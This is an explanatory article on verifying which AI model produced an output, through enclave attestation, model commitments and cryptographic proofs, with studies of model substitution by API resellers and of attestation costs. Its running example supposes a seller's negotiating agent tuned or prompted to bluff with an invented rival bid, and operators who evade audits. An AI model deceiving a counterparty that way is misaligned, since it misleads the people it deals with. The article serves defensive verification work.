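# Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs for verifying which AI model produced an output

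## What has to be proved to show which model acted?

Verifiable inference means attaching evidence to an AI model's output so that someone who did not run the model can check which model produced it. The question arises because many people use large language models over a network, on someone else's machines, and get back only text. The evidence could be a signed statement from a secure chip about the software it loaded, or a mathematical proof that a particular set of stored numbers produced the output.

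Suppose a print shop uses an agent, a program built on a language model that acts on someone's behalf, to negotiate the price of a used press. The seller also uses an agent, and says it runs a named model that an outside laboratory has tested and found very unlikely to invent rival bids. Halfway through, the seller's agent writes that another customer has offered 9,000 euros. The buyer's agent should take that fairly seriously if the tested model wrote it, and much less seriously if it came from another model that the seller tuned to bluff, but it can't tell which from the message alone.

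### The claim, part by part

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces roughly the length of a short word. Its weights are the stored numbers, often many billions, that together with the architecture (the fixed sequence of calculations) determine what it computes. Inference means running the model on an input to produce output tokens. Each step gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The operator, the party under suspicion, is whoever runs the machine, here the seller or a company the seller pays.

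Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper on a proof system for language models, writes the claim that needs evidence as

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the output, W the weights, x the input, and r the sampling seed, a number from which the software derives its random draws. F is the whole procedure that turns these into text, down to the rounding of each number. The operator acts as prover, the party that produces the evidence, and the buyer's agent as verifier, the party that checks it. The equation is worth little until something outside the operator's control pins down each of its letters.

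A proof has to identify the weights, W. Otherwise the operator can truthfully show that some model wrote the sentence, but the buyer cannot tell which one. The usual remedy is a hash, a short string computed from a file of any size, such that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. *Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, gives the example of a hash that stands for a private database, so that a verifier knows the same database answered a whole series of queries. A model commitment is a short published value that fixes a model's weights in the same way, without necessarily revealing them. If the model is open, anyone can download the weights and recompute Sable's commitment. If it is closed, the laboratory also has to put the commitment in its test report, because otherwise the buyer cannot tell whether the committed model is the one that was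 tested.

The input x includes the buyer's last message, the earlier turns of the conversation, and usually a hidden prompt containing instructions that the operator places before everything the buyer writes. An operator who can alter x freely can keep the tested weights and instruct the model to bluff. The operator can also reuse an old reply along with its proof, which is still valid. To prevent this, the client picks a new number, called a nonce, for each request, and the evidence has to incorporate it.

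An unfixed seed is easier to overlook. Suppose the tested model would invent a rival bid once in a thousand draws. An operator who can rerun it a thousand times with new seeds has about a 63% chance of getting at least one such reply, and every such reply satisfies the equation for the right weights and input. So Solberg requires a seed that the server did not choose, and Sable derives it from the client's nonce. According to Solberg, FlashProve, a proof system from Anthropic, does not check sampling.

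Kind (2025), in *What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?*, splits the guarantee into input, parameter, model and output integrity. Parameter integrity covers settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the random draw favours likely tokens. These settings belong to F here, because the same weights at a different temperature make a different agent. Output integrity means that the client receives the model's text complete and unchanged. Solberg notes that a reply cut short still verifies in FlashProve, as a shorter reply. This could matter a good deal in a negotiation, where "we accept 8,500 if you collect it by Friday" becomes a different offer if it is cut off after the number.

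### How an operator can cheat

*FlashProve-Next*, by the independent researcher Song (2026), gives the fullest list of cheats, limited to those that are common in practice. The table shows which part of the claim each cheat makes false.

| What the operator does | What no longer holds |
|---|---|
| Runs a smaller or older model, or routes to a cheaper one when the servers are busy | W |
| Stores the weights, or intermediate values, in fewer bits than advertised (heavier quantization) | W or F |
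| Skips layers, or uses fewer of the specialised blocks ("experts") that the model normally consults | F |
| Drops earlier turns or shortens the span of text the model can use | x |
| Changes the hidden prompt, or lowers the amount of reasoning before the answer | x or F |
| Lets a small draft model propose tokens and omits the large model's check of them | F |
| Returns a stored reply to an earlier, similar request | x, including the nonce |

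Song considers a provider who wants to save computing costs. The seller of the printing press wants to win the deal, so different entries matter. Changing the hidden prompt saves almost nothing but may help the seller most. Rerunning the model to get a favourable answer costs extra, so it doesn't belong on a list of ways to save money. Song's guarantees don't cover one form of rerunning, in which the operator tries many values for the random number it contributes to the protocol.

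### Substitution in commercial services

Swapped and altered models do turn up in the market. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test that needs only text. The auditor sends the same prompts to a commercial endpoint (the network address of a hosted model) and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts how often two completions have the same token in the same position. If completions match less often across the two sources than within a single source, the sources differ. The false-alarm rate was set at 5%. With 25 Wikipedia prompts, an average of ten samples per prompt and completions of up to 50 tokens, the test had a median power (the chance of catching a difference that exists) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions.

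They then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies sold in summer 2024 as four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had released. A difference of this sort can come from undisclosed quantization or from a faulty setting, so it does not establish that anyone swapped the model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the research before publication.)

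Unofficial resellers do worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and examined 24 endpoints at three of them. The study used LLMmap, which sends chosen questions and matches the answers against a database of known models. LLMmap identified 11 endpoints (45.83%) as a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model only loosely. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper open model.

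Some of the other mismatches are hard to explain by a profit motive. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5, and two sold as Gemini-2.0-flash looked like the newer Gemini-2.5-flash. Tool error probably does not explain all the mismatches. In a controlled trial on six endpoints running known models, LLMmap raised a false alarm 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm.

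Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on medical exam questions through Google's own service, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. LLMmap still identified all three resellers' models as Gemini-2.5-flash. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the weights may have been right and something in x or F wrong. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as support for a model's identity rather than proof of it.

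### Why tests on the text miss rare substitution

Small changes to a model are hard to detect from its text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to tell four open models from their own quantized copies, with 10,000 training samples per version. Accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% between unrelated models and about 80% between sizes within one family. Asking a model to identify itself is also unreliable. A hidden prompt telling other models they were Meta's LLaMA sharply reduced the accuracy of that check, and models correctly answered questions about their parameter count or quantization less than 5% of the time.

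Occasional substitution defeats better tests too. Cai and colleagues ran Gao's equality test on 70-billion-parameter Llama models while mixing in samples from a copy quantized to 8-bit integers. When 20% of the samples came from that copy, power fell to about 0.05, the same as the false-alarm rate, so the test no longer carried any information. (On smaller models they found power below 0.2 even with every sample from the quantized copy, a good deal lower than Gao and colleagues' median.)

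A little algebra explains the steep fall. Let P be the distribution of replies from the honest model, R that of the substitute, and ε the share of requests that the operator diverts. The client then sees

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, so Q − P = ε(R − P).

The equality test measures a squared distance, which scales with ε². At ε = 0.2, the squared distance is one twenty-fifth of its value at ε = 1, so the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many samples.

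Newer tests do better. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask an endpoint to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they favour. They send each of five prompts 50 times. Across 240 pairs of claimed and actual models, drawn from 16 models, those 250 requests were usually enough to detect a complete swap. For the four models whose costs they calculated, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents per audit.

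*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests for partial substitution by counting individual replies that the honest model would seldom give. If a substitute answers a fraction ε of requests and gives such a reply with probability q, while the honest model almost never does, the first one should appear after about 1/(εq) requests. The number of requests needed therefore grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². For pairs of models that differ clearly enough, the method detected 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017.

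These tests measure an endpoint's average behaviour, but the buyer of the printing press needs to judge a single sentence. If the operator diverts one request in a thousand, an audit of 250 requests has about a 78% chance of containing no diverted replies. An operator who diverts only requests that mention a price, and never those that look like an audit, can pass every time. Miao and colleagues list relays that recognise audit requests among the problems still to solve.

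A hidden prompt can also make a test reject the correct model. When Miao and colleagues made large changes to the prompt around GPT-6 Sol without changing the model, their test rejected it in every audit. A seller's agent will nearly always have a private prompt, so an honest seller would fail a comparison with the bare model.

### What counts as a proof

The buyer therefore needs evidence attached to the particular reply. Russinovich and colleagues describe the general form of such a proof. The prover and verifier agree on a property with some public and some private inputs, and the prover shows that it knows private inputs for which the property holds. Here the commitment, request, nonce and reply are public, while the weights and perhaps the hidden prompt stay private.

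A proof system is sound if the verifier almost never accepts a false claim, and its soundness error is the highest probability that the verifier accepts one. It is complete if the verifier almost always accepts a true claim from an honest prover. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns only that the claim is true, and not, for example, the model's weights. Russinovich and colleagues use the same terms for signed reports from secure chips, which are sound provided the hardware is trustworthy.

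Text tests have rough counterparts to the first two properties. LLMmap misses 5% of substitutions, which corresponds to soundness error, and raises false alarms 3% of the time, which corresponds to a failure of completeness. Song aims for a soundness error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, even against an operator who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts. The claim being proved, however, allows a stated share of the computation to be faulty. For completeness, he aims for an honest service to fail to produce a proof for at most one reply in about a million. Keeping these failures rare also protects secrets, because if they depend on hidden numbers inside the model, an outsider can learn about those numbers by counting failures.

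### Text, action and conduct

Three claims about the seller's agent are easily confused: that these weights produced this text, that this text caused this action, and that these weights behave well. Chip reports and cryptographic proofs of inference are evidence for the first claim, but they don't show what happened after the model produced the text. Linking the text to an action requires a further mechanism. Without one, the tested model may write "we accept 8,500" while a separate program between the model and the seller's order system sends an invoice for 9,500, and the proof that the model wrote the sentence remains valid.

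The laboratory's tests are meant to establish that a model behaves well, but they reveal little about how it behaves when someone has given it false information. Agents look things up, and Song states that his proofs do not cover whether outside tool results are true. If the seller's own database contains an invented bid of 9,000 euros, the tested model can mistake it for a real one and pass it on, even with the right weights, an unaltered hidden prompt and a seed the buyer supplied.

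## How does hardware attestation tie a reply to a model, and what does it cost?

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is an area of memory that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In remote attestation, the processor signs a statement about the software it loaded there, and anyone who receives the statement can check the signature. If the seller of the printing press runs its agent in a TEE, the buyer's agent can ask for such a statement before deciding how much weight to give the 9,000-euro bid.

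Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover both the CPU and the GPU. On the CPU, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a confidential virtual machine (VM), a complete simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's older SGX protects a single program. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode for its GPUs with the H100 generation.

### From a factory key to a signed reply

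Hardware attestation relies on a secret identity key, unique to each GPU, that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes this step and pieces together how the rest of the largely undocumented system works. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the key, and further certificates link it to a root key that NVIDIA controls. Intel and AMD use similar chains of certificates for their CPUs. Anyone with the vendor's public root key can therefore check that a signature came from a genuine chip, as long as the vendor has kept its own keys safe.

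When the host machine starts a confidential VM, the CPU hashes the VM's initial memory. On Intel machines the resulting measurement has the name MRTD. It covers only the starting state, as Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out, so Intel also provides registers for what the VM loads later. Software can add to these registers but cannot overwrite them. Each new entry h changes the register's value R to

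R′ = H(R, h)

where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every entry and on their order, so nobody can quietly remove one afterwards.

The VM can now request a quote, a signed copy of these measurements. In the procedure *EnclaveX* (2026) describes for Intel machines, the VM obtains a report from Intel's TDX module and forwards it to a separate enclave on the host, which signs it. The quote also has a small field, the report data, that software inside the VM can fill with any data. This field makes it possible to connect the rest of the chain to the CPU's signature.

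When software in the VM sends the GPU a nonce, the GPU returns its own signed report, which includes the nonce. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 derives the signing key from its factory secret and from measurements of its firmware. The report holds 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. NVIDIA publishes signed files with the correct hashes and runs an online service for checking whether it has revoked a certificate.

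A genuine CPU quote and a genuine GPU report could still come from two unrelated machines. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) addresses this by having the VM place the GPU report in the report-data field of its own CPU quote. Only software inside the VM can fill that field, so the quote shows that this VM obtained the GPU report.

The two chips communicate over a connection called PCIe, which the operator can tap. At start-up, the GPU and its driver, which runs inside the VM, agree on a shared secret. The driver derives separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic (44 keys on an H100). The chips encrypt data before sending it and use counters to reject old messages. Gu and colleagues found gaps in this protection. The system encrypts the content of some control commands but leaves their queue positions readable and changeable, so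 an attacker might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They reported the problem to NVIDIA.

At this point the buyer's agent can establish that a protected VM exists, but the reply might have come from somewhere else. An operator could fetch a quote from an honest server and write the replies on another machine. To prevent this, the VM generates a key pair whose private half never leaves it, and puts the public half into the report data. The open-source framework dstack does something similar with RA-TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic. (zkSecurity reviewed RA-TLS in its audit of dstack.)

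The report-data field is too small to hold everything, so software normally stores a hash there. A quote that covers the whole chain could contain

d = H(pk, n, G, h_W)

where pk is the VM's public key, n the client's nonce, G the GPU report and h_W a hash of the model's weights. The server then signs each reply y to a request x with the private key that matches pk, and includes a new nonce for each request.

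Full attestation is slow enough that a client would not want to repeat it for every message. Biderman, Narayan and Ré found in *Mind the Trust Gap* that attesting the CPU and GPU of a rented H100 server took two to six seconds at the start of each chat. After that, the messages needed only encryption and signatures, which added milliseconds.

*AEX* (2026) proposes a format for signing requests and replies in existing commercial services. It distinguishes a signature on the first part of a streamed reply from a signature on the complete reply, so a client could tell if an operator had cut off the end of "we accept 8,500 if you collect it by Friday". AEX on its own uses ordinary keys that the provider publishes, so a dishonest provider could sign the output of a substituted model. A key that exists only inside an attested VM makes that much harder.

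### Where the weights enter the chain

A quote over the server's code alone does not identify a model. The server normally reads the weights from disk after the VM has started, so MRTD is the same whichever weights it loads. The GPU report covers the GPU's firmware and configuration, so it doesn't identify the weights either. An operator could therefore run the same server program with a different weights file and get the same measurements.

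The usual remedy is for the measured program to hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in the evidence. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that does this once at start-up and reuses the hash for every later reply. It also commits to each party's private input before the computation begins. A final attestation ties the model, inputs and hidden system prompt to the output.

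That system's hash covers both the base model and an adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. If the hash covered only the base model, the seller could load the tested base weights, add an adapter trained to bluff, and still show the buyer a matching hash.

Another option is to put the expected hash in a measured configuration file and have the program load only weights that match it. Imamura describes this arrangement for containers, which are packaged programs. The quote includes the hash of a policy, the policy lists the permitted containers, and measured software inside the VM launches only those. A policy could list a weights file in the same way.

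Both methods depend on what the measured program does. A program could hash the tested weights and then run different ones, and its measurement would still be genuine. The buyer's agent, or someone it relies on, has to know that the program with this measurement hashes the same bytes that it sends to the GPU. If the code is public and anyone can rebuild it into an identical file, an expert can inspect the source and calculate the expected measurement. If the code is secret, Imamura notes, the verifier learns only that a program with a given hash is running, and has to trust the developer about what it does.

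Imamura proposes a way round this for developers who don't want to publish their code. One enclave builds the program and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the finished file, an idea from earlier work by Hugenroth and colleagues. A second enclave runs automated audits on the same source and signs the results. The verifier checks that both statements contain the same source hash. Imamura's prototype ran Bandit, a tool that looks for security faults in Python code, inside an SGX enclave. Passing Bandit wouldn't show that a server hashes the right weights, so tying a reply to a model would need a more specific audit. The developer can also run many audits and present only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that the verifier specify the audit in advance.

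Enclaves can also show that a quantized model was made from a particular original. A laboratory may test a model at full precision while the service runs a quantized copy, so the two files have different hashes even if everyone is honest. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes running safety benchmarks inside an enclave, which receives the developer's encrypted model, quantizes it, and signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions. A buyer could then trace the served copy back to the original. The statement doesn't show that the two versions behave alike, so the laboratory should ideally test the quantized copy.

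### What the buyer's agent has to check

In order, the buyer's agent should:

1. Choose a new nonce and ask the server for its evidence.
2. Check that the CPU's certificates lead to a root key it already has from Intel or AMD, that the vendor has not revoked any of them, and that the signature on the quote is valid.
3. Confirm that debugging is off, since debugging tools would let the operator watch or change the program.
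4. Compare the launch measurement and the later register entries with values calculated from code that somebody has inspected.
5. Check the GPU report's certificates, signature and nonce, compare its records with NVIDIA's published values, and confirm that the GPU is in confidential mode.
6. Recalculate the report-data field to confirm that it contains the session key, nonce, GPU report and weight hash.
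7. Compare the weight hash with the model commitment in the laboratory's test report.
8. Encrypt the request to the session key, add a new nonce, and check that the signature on the reply covers the exact request and the complete text.

It should stop at the first failure. Software inside the VM usually checks the GPU and reports the result. The buyer then relies on the measurement in step 4 to show that this software does the check properly. The software has to use its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate because, as Gu and colleagues explain, a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false one.

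If every chip, vendor key and program in the chain is sound, passing all eight checks establishes that the measured program, using the committed weights, received this request and produced this reply. In the equation y = F(W, x, r), the weight hash fixes W. The code measurements fix F, including how the production server rounds numbers, because the evidence covers the server's normal calculation.

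The other two letters depend on how the program works. The signature covers the buyer's message, but it covers the seller's hidden prompt only if the program signs that prompt too. Even then, the buyer can't tell from a hash of a private prompt whether the prompt contains an instruction to bluff. The program could accept only a published prompt, or show the prompt to an auditor.

The measured program can derive the random seed r from the client's nonce, which prevents the operator from rerunning the model until the model invents a rival bid. Encryption alone gives some protection, since the operator can't choose among replies it can't read. But a seller will usually want to see what its own agent is offering before the deal is done, so deriving the seed from the nonce seems safer.

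### A deployed chain: Venice

Venice sells access to AI models, some of which run in enclaves with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. It offers two versions of the service. Venice states in its documentation that requests in the basic version still reach its own servers as readable text. In the end-to-end encrypted version, Venice passes on only encrypted data.

In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar reports an audit of the encrypted version from August 2026. He had written one of the client programs for that version and spent a few days on the audit, with help from two language models.

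After leaving the user's computer, a request passes through a gateway, a router and a GPU server. Another company, Phala, operates the gateway. Bednar's client checks the gateway's quote against Intel's root certificates, then encrypts the prompt to the key inside the quote. The gateway decrypts the prompt and forwards it to the router. The gateway's code, rather than the user's client, fetches the router's quote, checks it, and ties the encrypted connection to the key in that quote. The user can rely on this check to the extent that the gateway's measurement identifies the code that performs it.

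The gateway also signs a receipt containing the result of the check and a hash of the router's quote. Bednar downloaded that quote and verified it himself, so the chain worked as far as the second machine.

He also found several shortcomings. The gateway runs a development version of its operating system, with remote login and a serial console switched on. The image is not public, so an outsider cannot rebuild it to work out what the measurement should be, and therefore cannot complete step 4 of the checklist.

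The gateway also builds its server program from source code each time it starts. The measurement identifies the exact version of the source, but the build also uses unmeasured files from a persistent cache. Somebody who could alter the cache might change the finished program without changing the measurement. Measuring a finished program file would avoid the problem.

Bednar, who posted a summary on the social network Nostr as Juraj (2026), considers two other gaps more serious for privacy. The gateway's start-up script can install a login key for the root account, which has full control of the machine, and the attestation doesn't show whether anyone used this option. If someone did, an outsider could read every prompt. The software on the GPU server is also unmeasured and could log the prompts.

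Failed checks don't always stop a request. The gateway can block a prompt when the next machine fails attestation, but this setting is off on Venice's route, so the gateway records the failure and sends the prompt anyway. If a client tries to turn on the stricter setting, Venice's service rejects the request. The gateway also doesn't disclose its nonce for the next machine, so a user can't tell whether the router's quote is current.

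The attestation also doesn't cover the model weights. Bednar leaves this off his list of privacy gaps because a swapped model might give worse answers but would not leak the prompt. That is reasonable for someone who wants private conversations, but this is the most important gap for the buyer of the printing press, because every available check could pass and the buyer still wouldn't know which model had answered.

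The encrypted service also cannot carry structured tool calls, the messages that a model uses to operate other programs. Bednar's client has to guess them from the model's ordinary text, and he found that agent sessions broke down after a few exchanges.

Other deployments have similar weaknesses. Andrew Miller tests about twenty private inference providers daily. In *Is private inference real yet?*, he puts Venice's infrastructure at stage 0 or 1 of his scale, depending on which company runs the model. He gives stage 0 to the Phala models at another service, Redpill, because they boot development images and their start-up script allows for the operator's login keys. He notes that no check by the client can fix this. Tinfoil reached stage 1 because an audit found that the settings its operator controls do not touch the user's prompt.

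Large companies make such mistakes too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review of the system Meta built on AMD and NVIDIA hardware for AI features in WhatsApp. The auditors found 28 issues, including eight that might have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. Their first lesson is never to trust data outside the measurement, and Venice's build cache illustrates the risk.

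### Anthropic's and Google's designs

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a design for accelerators that don't all support confidential computing. Most of the inference server stays outside the trusted area. A small program called the loader runs in a separate VM, decrypts the prompts and weights, and passes them to the accelerator. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed after review by several engineers. A security chip measures each stage of the loader's start-up, and a keyserver releases the decryption keys only if the measurement is right. Anthropic has to design around other companies' hardware, and it would still rely on its cloud providers to protect the data centre and the software that separates VMs. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on accelerators that Google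 makes, in servers that Google operates. The user's device checks an attestation before it sends any data.

Both companies are mainly trying to keep data secret. Anthropic's loader works the same way for different model architectures, so a customer could not tell from its measurement which Claude model had answered. The keyserver might make this possible if each model had its own decryption key, because a record of which key the loader received would be evidence of which weights it could open. Anthropic does not propose this in its post, and the longer report by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company, covers only how to keep the model confidential during inference.

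### Measured costs

The three main sets of measurements come from groups with different interests. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zurich tested both CPUs and an H100 for *Confidential LLM Inference*, with hardware and financial support from Intel. Biderman and colleagues built a research prototype at Stanford. Asad and Grunseid (2026) work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, they used a machine with NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs and ran the same models with its confidential features on and off.

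In the table, batch size is the number of requests the server processes together. Asad and Grunseid instead report the number of concurrent requests, which is roughly comparable.

| Study | Hardware | Model | Batch or concurrent requests | Metric | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel CPU, SGX | Llama2 7B | 6 for throughput, 1 for latency | Throughput and latency | 4.8–6.2% |
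| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel CPU, TDX | Llama2 7B | 6 for throughput, 1 for latency | Throughput and latency | 5.5–10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2 7B | Various | Throughput | 4.4–7.5% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 3B model | 4–16 | Slowdown | 28.5% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 8B model | 4–16 | Slowdown | 4.6% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 32B model | Average over 1–128 | Queries per second | 0.3% |
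| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 | Throughput | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B, quantized | 1–32 | Throughput | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 32 | Throughput | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 32 | Throughput | 2.8–3.6% |

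The loss of speed ranges from almost nothing to more than a third, and the software seems to matter as much as the chip. A GPU does arithmetic at nearly the same speed in confidential mode. The delays come when instructions or data move from one chip to another.

To generate a token, the CPU sends the GPU instructions that each start a small program on the GPU. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, sending one instruction took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode. When they ran Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 with the serving software vLLM, each step needed about 185 instructions. At a batch size of 8, confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds to each 4.51-millisecond step, and throughput fell from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179.

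This also explains why larger batches usually help. If c is the extra time per step and t(B) is the normal time for a batch of B requests, the share of throughput lost is

c / (t(B) + c).

For the vLLM test this gives 2.28 / 6.79, or about 34%. A larger batch adds arithmetic to each GPU step but needs roughly the same number of instructions, so t grows while c stays about the same. If the normal step took 13 milliseconds, the loss would be about 15%. Bigger models and longer inputs have a similar effect, which fits the gap between the 3B and 32B models in the Stanford results. In the ETH Zurich tests on the H100, the loss also fell from 7.5% towards 4.4% as batches and inputs grew.

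Serving software can reduce c directly by recording the whole series of instructions and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without this technique and 1.04 times as long with it. Real serving programs split the recording into pieces, so vLLM still sent 185 instructions.

On CPUs, the slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data on its way to and from memory. Larger batches help here too, since the processor does more arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. Chrapek and colleagues found that, with 8-bit weights, the throughput loss under TDX fell from 9–11% to 6% or less at a batch size of 64. Longer inputs helped only up to about 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the loss rose again because the model had to fetch so much stored context for each new token.

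Larger batches can increase the loss on GPUs, however. With standard serving software, the loss for Qwen3-8B on one B200 rose from 34.4% at 16 concurrent requests to 38.9% at 64. Normally the server copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next step, but confidential mode forces the GPU to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, the same as without confidential mode. An operator who runs standard software without this change may well see the larger loss.

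Biderman and colleagues also saw the overhead rise at batch sizes of 32 and above, but they don't explain why. The forced waiting is one possible cause, but they used a different GPU, so it's hard to be sure.

Running a model across several GPUs adds further overhead. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100 does not protect the direct links between GPUs, so confidential traffic has to go through the host. The B200 encrypts those links, which reduced their bandwidth by about 10 to 18% in Asad and Grunseid's measurements. The effect on the whole service is smaller because the GPUs spend only part of their time exchanging data.

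With eight B200s, the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 was within measurement noise at up to eight concurrent requests, then rose to 5.4% at 64 and stayed there at 128. Each request in this test had 1,024 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens. The loss is larger for shorter replies, because the GPUs exchange much more data while reading the prompt than while writing the reply. At 32 concurrent requests, the loss was 14.4% for replies of 256 tokens and 1.1% for replies of 2,048. These are single runs, which vary by about two percentage points. Agents that negotiate in messages of a few sentences will probably see a loss closer to 14.4%.

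The loss also depends on how the operator divides the model. If several GPUs share each layer's work, they have to combine their results at every layer. Using four GPUs instead of eight for MiniMax-M2.7 roughly halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput. In a separate test with less favourable software settings, two GPUs shared the model's attention calculations, which relate each token to the earlier ones. The loss grew from 9% with 4,000 input tokens to 14.5% with 32,000. In the Qwen3.5-397B setup, which did not divide those calculations, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

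Techniques that require more communication between CPU and GPU can reduce throughput further. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, built a confidential serving system that also keeps different users' data apart. It lost up to 7% of throughput in normal use, but up to 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Some of that loss comes from keeping users' data apart. Shi and colleagues do not aim to ensure that replies are correct. They assume that users would notice badly degraded answers, but the tests in the previous section give good reason to doubt this.

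Start-up also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from the CPU to a B200 at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, against 51.6 without it. At those speeds, loading 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 40 seconds instead of 3. Another of their tests reached about 10 gigabytes per second, which would reduce the loading time to 14 seconds. The server keeps the weights in the GPU's memory, so it transfers and hashes them only when it loads a model. Their figures do not include the time for attestation or for starting the VM.

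For small models, a confidential CPU can be cheaper than a confidential GPU. Using Google's cloud prices for the CPU, Chrapek and colleagues calculated that Llama2 7B cost up to twice as much per token on a confidential H100 as on a confidential CPU when batches were small, and about the same at a batch size of 128. Confidential CPUs do less well with models that don't fit in the memory attached to one processor. On a two-processor machine, TDX's overhead rose to between 12 and 24%, and SGX's reached as much as 230%, largely because neither placed data close to the processor that needed it. Chrapek and colleagues did not compare costs for models of that size, but they expected confidential H100s to lose some of their advantage with them too, because traffic between the GPUs has to go through the host.

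## Whom must one trust when the operator holds the machine?

The eight checks in the last section show which model produced a reply only if every chip, key and program behind the signatures is sound. The buyer of the printing press must therefore trust a fairly long list of companies and people, which may include the seller, because the seller may own the server.

### Everyone behind a valid quote

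*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, lists what a user must trust: AMD, the processor's firmware, whoever physically hosts the machine, and standard algorithms for encryption, signing and hashing. Russinovich and colleagues add the manufacturing process and the supply chain. The user must also trust the people who publish the correct measurements and write the checking software.

| What the buyer relies on | How it could fail by accident | How someone could make it fail |
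|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The vendor overlooks a flaw | The vendor builds in a weakness |
| Factory keys | Keys leak during manufacture | The vendor or an employee keeps copies, or certifies a key that is in no chip |
| Firmware | A bug lets the host run its own code | The vendor signs a doctored version |
| The vendor's root key | A thief gets hold of it | A government orders the vendor to sign |
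| The revocation service | A revocation arrives late | The vendor holds one back |
| Published measurements | The publisher misses a bug in the program | The publisher vouches for a dishonest program |
| Physical custody | The site is badly guarded | The operator attacks the chip, or lets someone else do it |
| The checking software | It skips a check | Its supplier leaves a check out |

Among the parties one must trust, the vendor appears most often. It could sign a false quote without breaking anything, because it knows each chip's attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

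A court could also compel the vendor to sign. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* points out that a government can force whoever holds a root key to use it and forbid them to tell anyone, and the resulting signature would verify like any other. TLSNotary develops a cryptographic alternative and acknowledges that it isn't neutral. The essay is about Amazon's enclaves, but Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hold root keys too. This is a remote worry in the sale of a used press, but it would be less so if one side of a deal were a government with power over the vendor.

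The two columns of the table are connected because a dishonest operator can exploit someone else's honest mistake. In the attacks described below, researchers found weaknesses in the chips and used them to produce or support false attestations, without any collusion by the vendors.

### Why model verification is a hard case

Vendors sold enclaves mainly to companies that rent cloud computers and don't want the cloud provider's staff or software to see their data. In most clouds, one company owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among customers. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a design that protects customers' data from a malicious hypervisor but still requires them to trust that company not to attack the chip physically.

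That is reasonable for a cloud customer. A large provider has guards, a reputation to protect, and little to gain from opening up one server to read one customer's files. But the seller of the press gains directly if the buyer believes in a rival bid that doesn't exist, and it can keep the server in its own office, with nobody watching, for as long as it likes.

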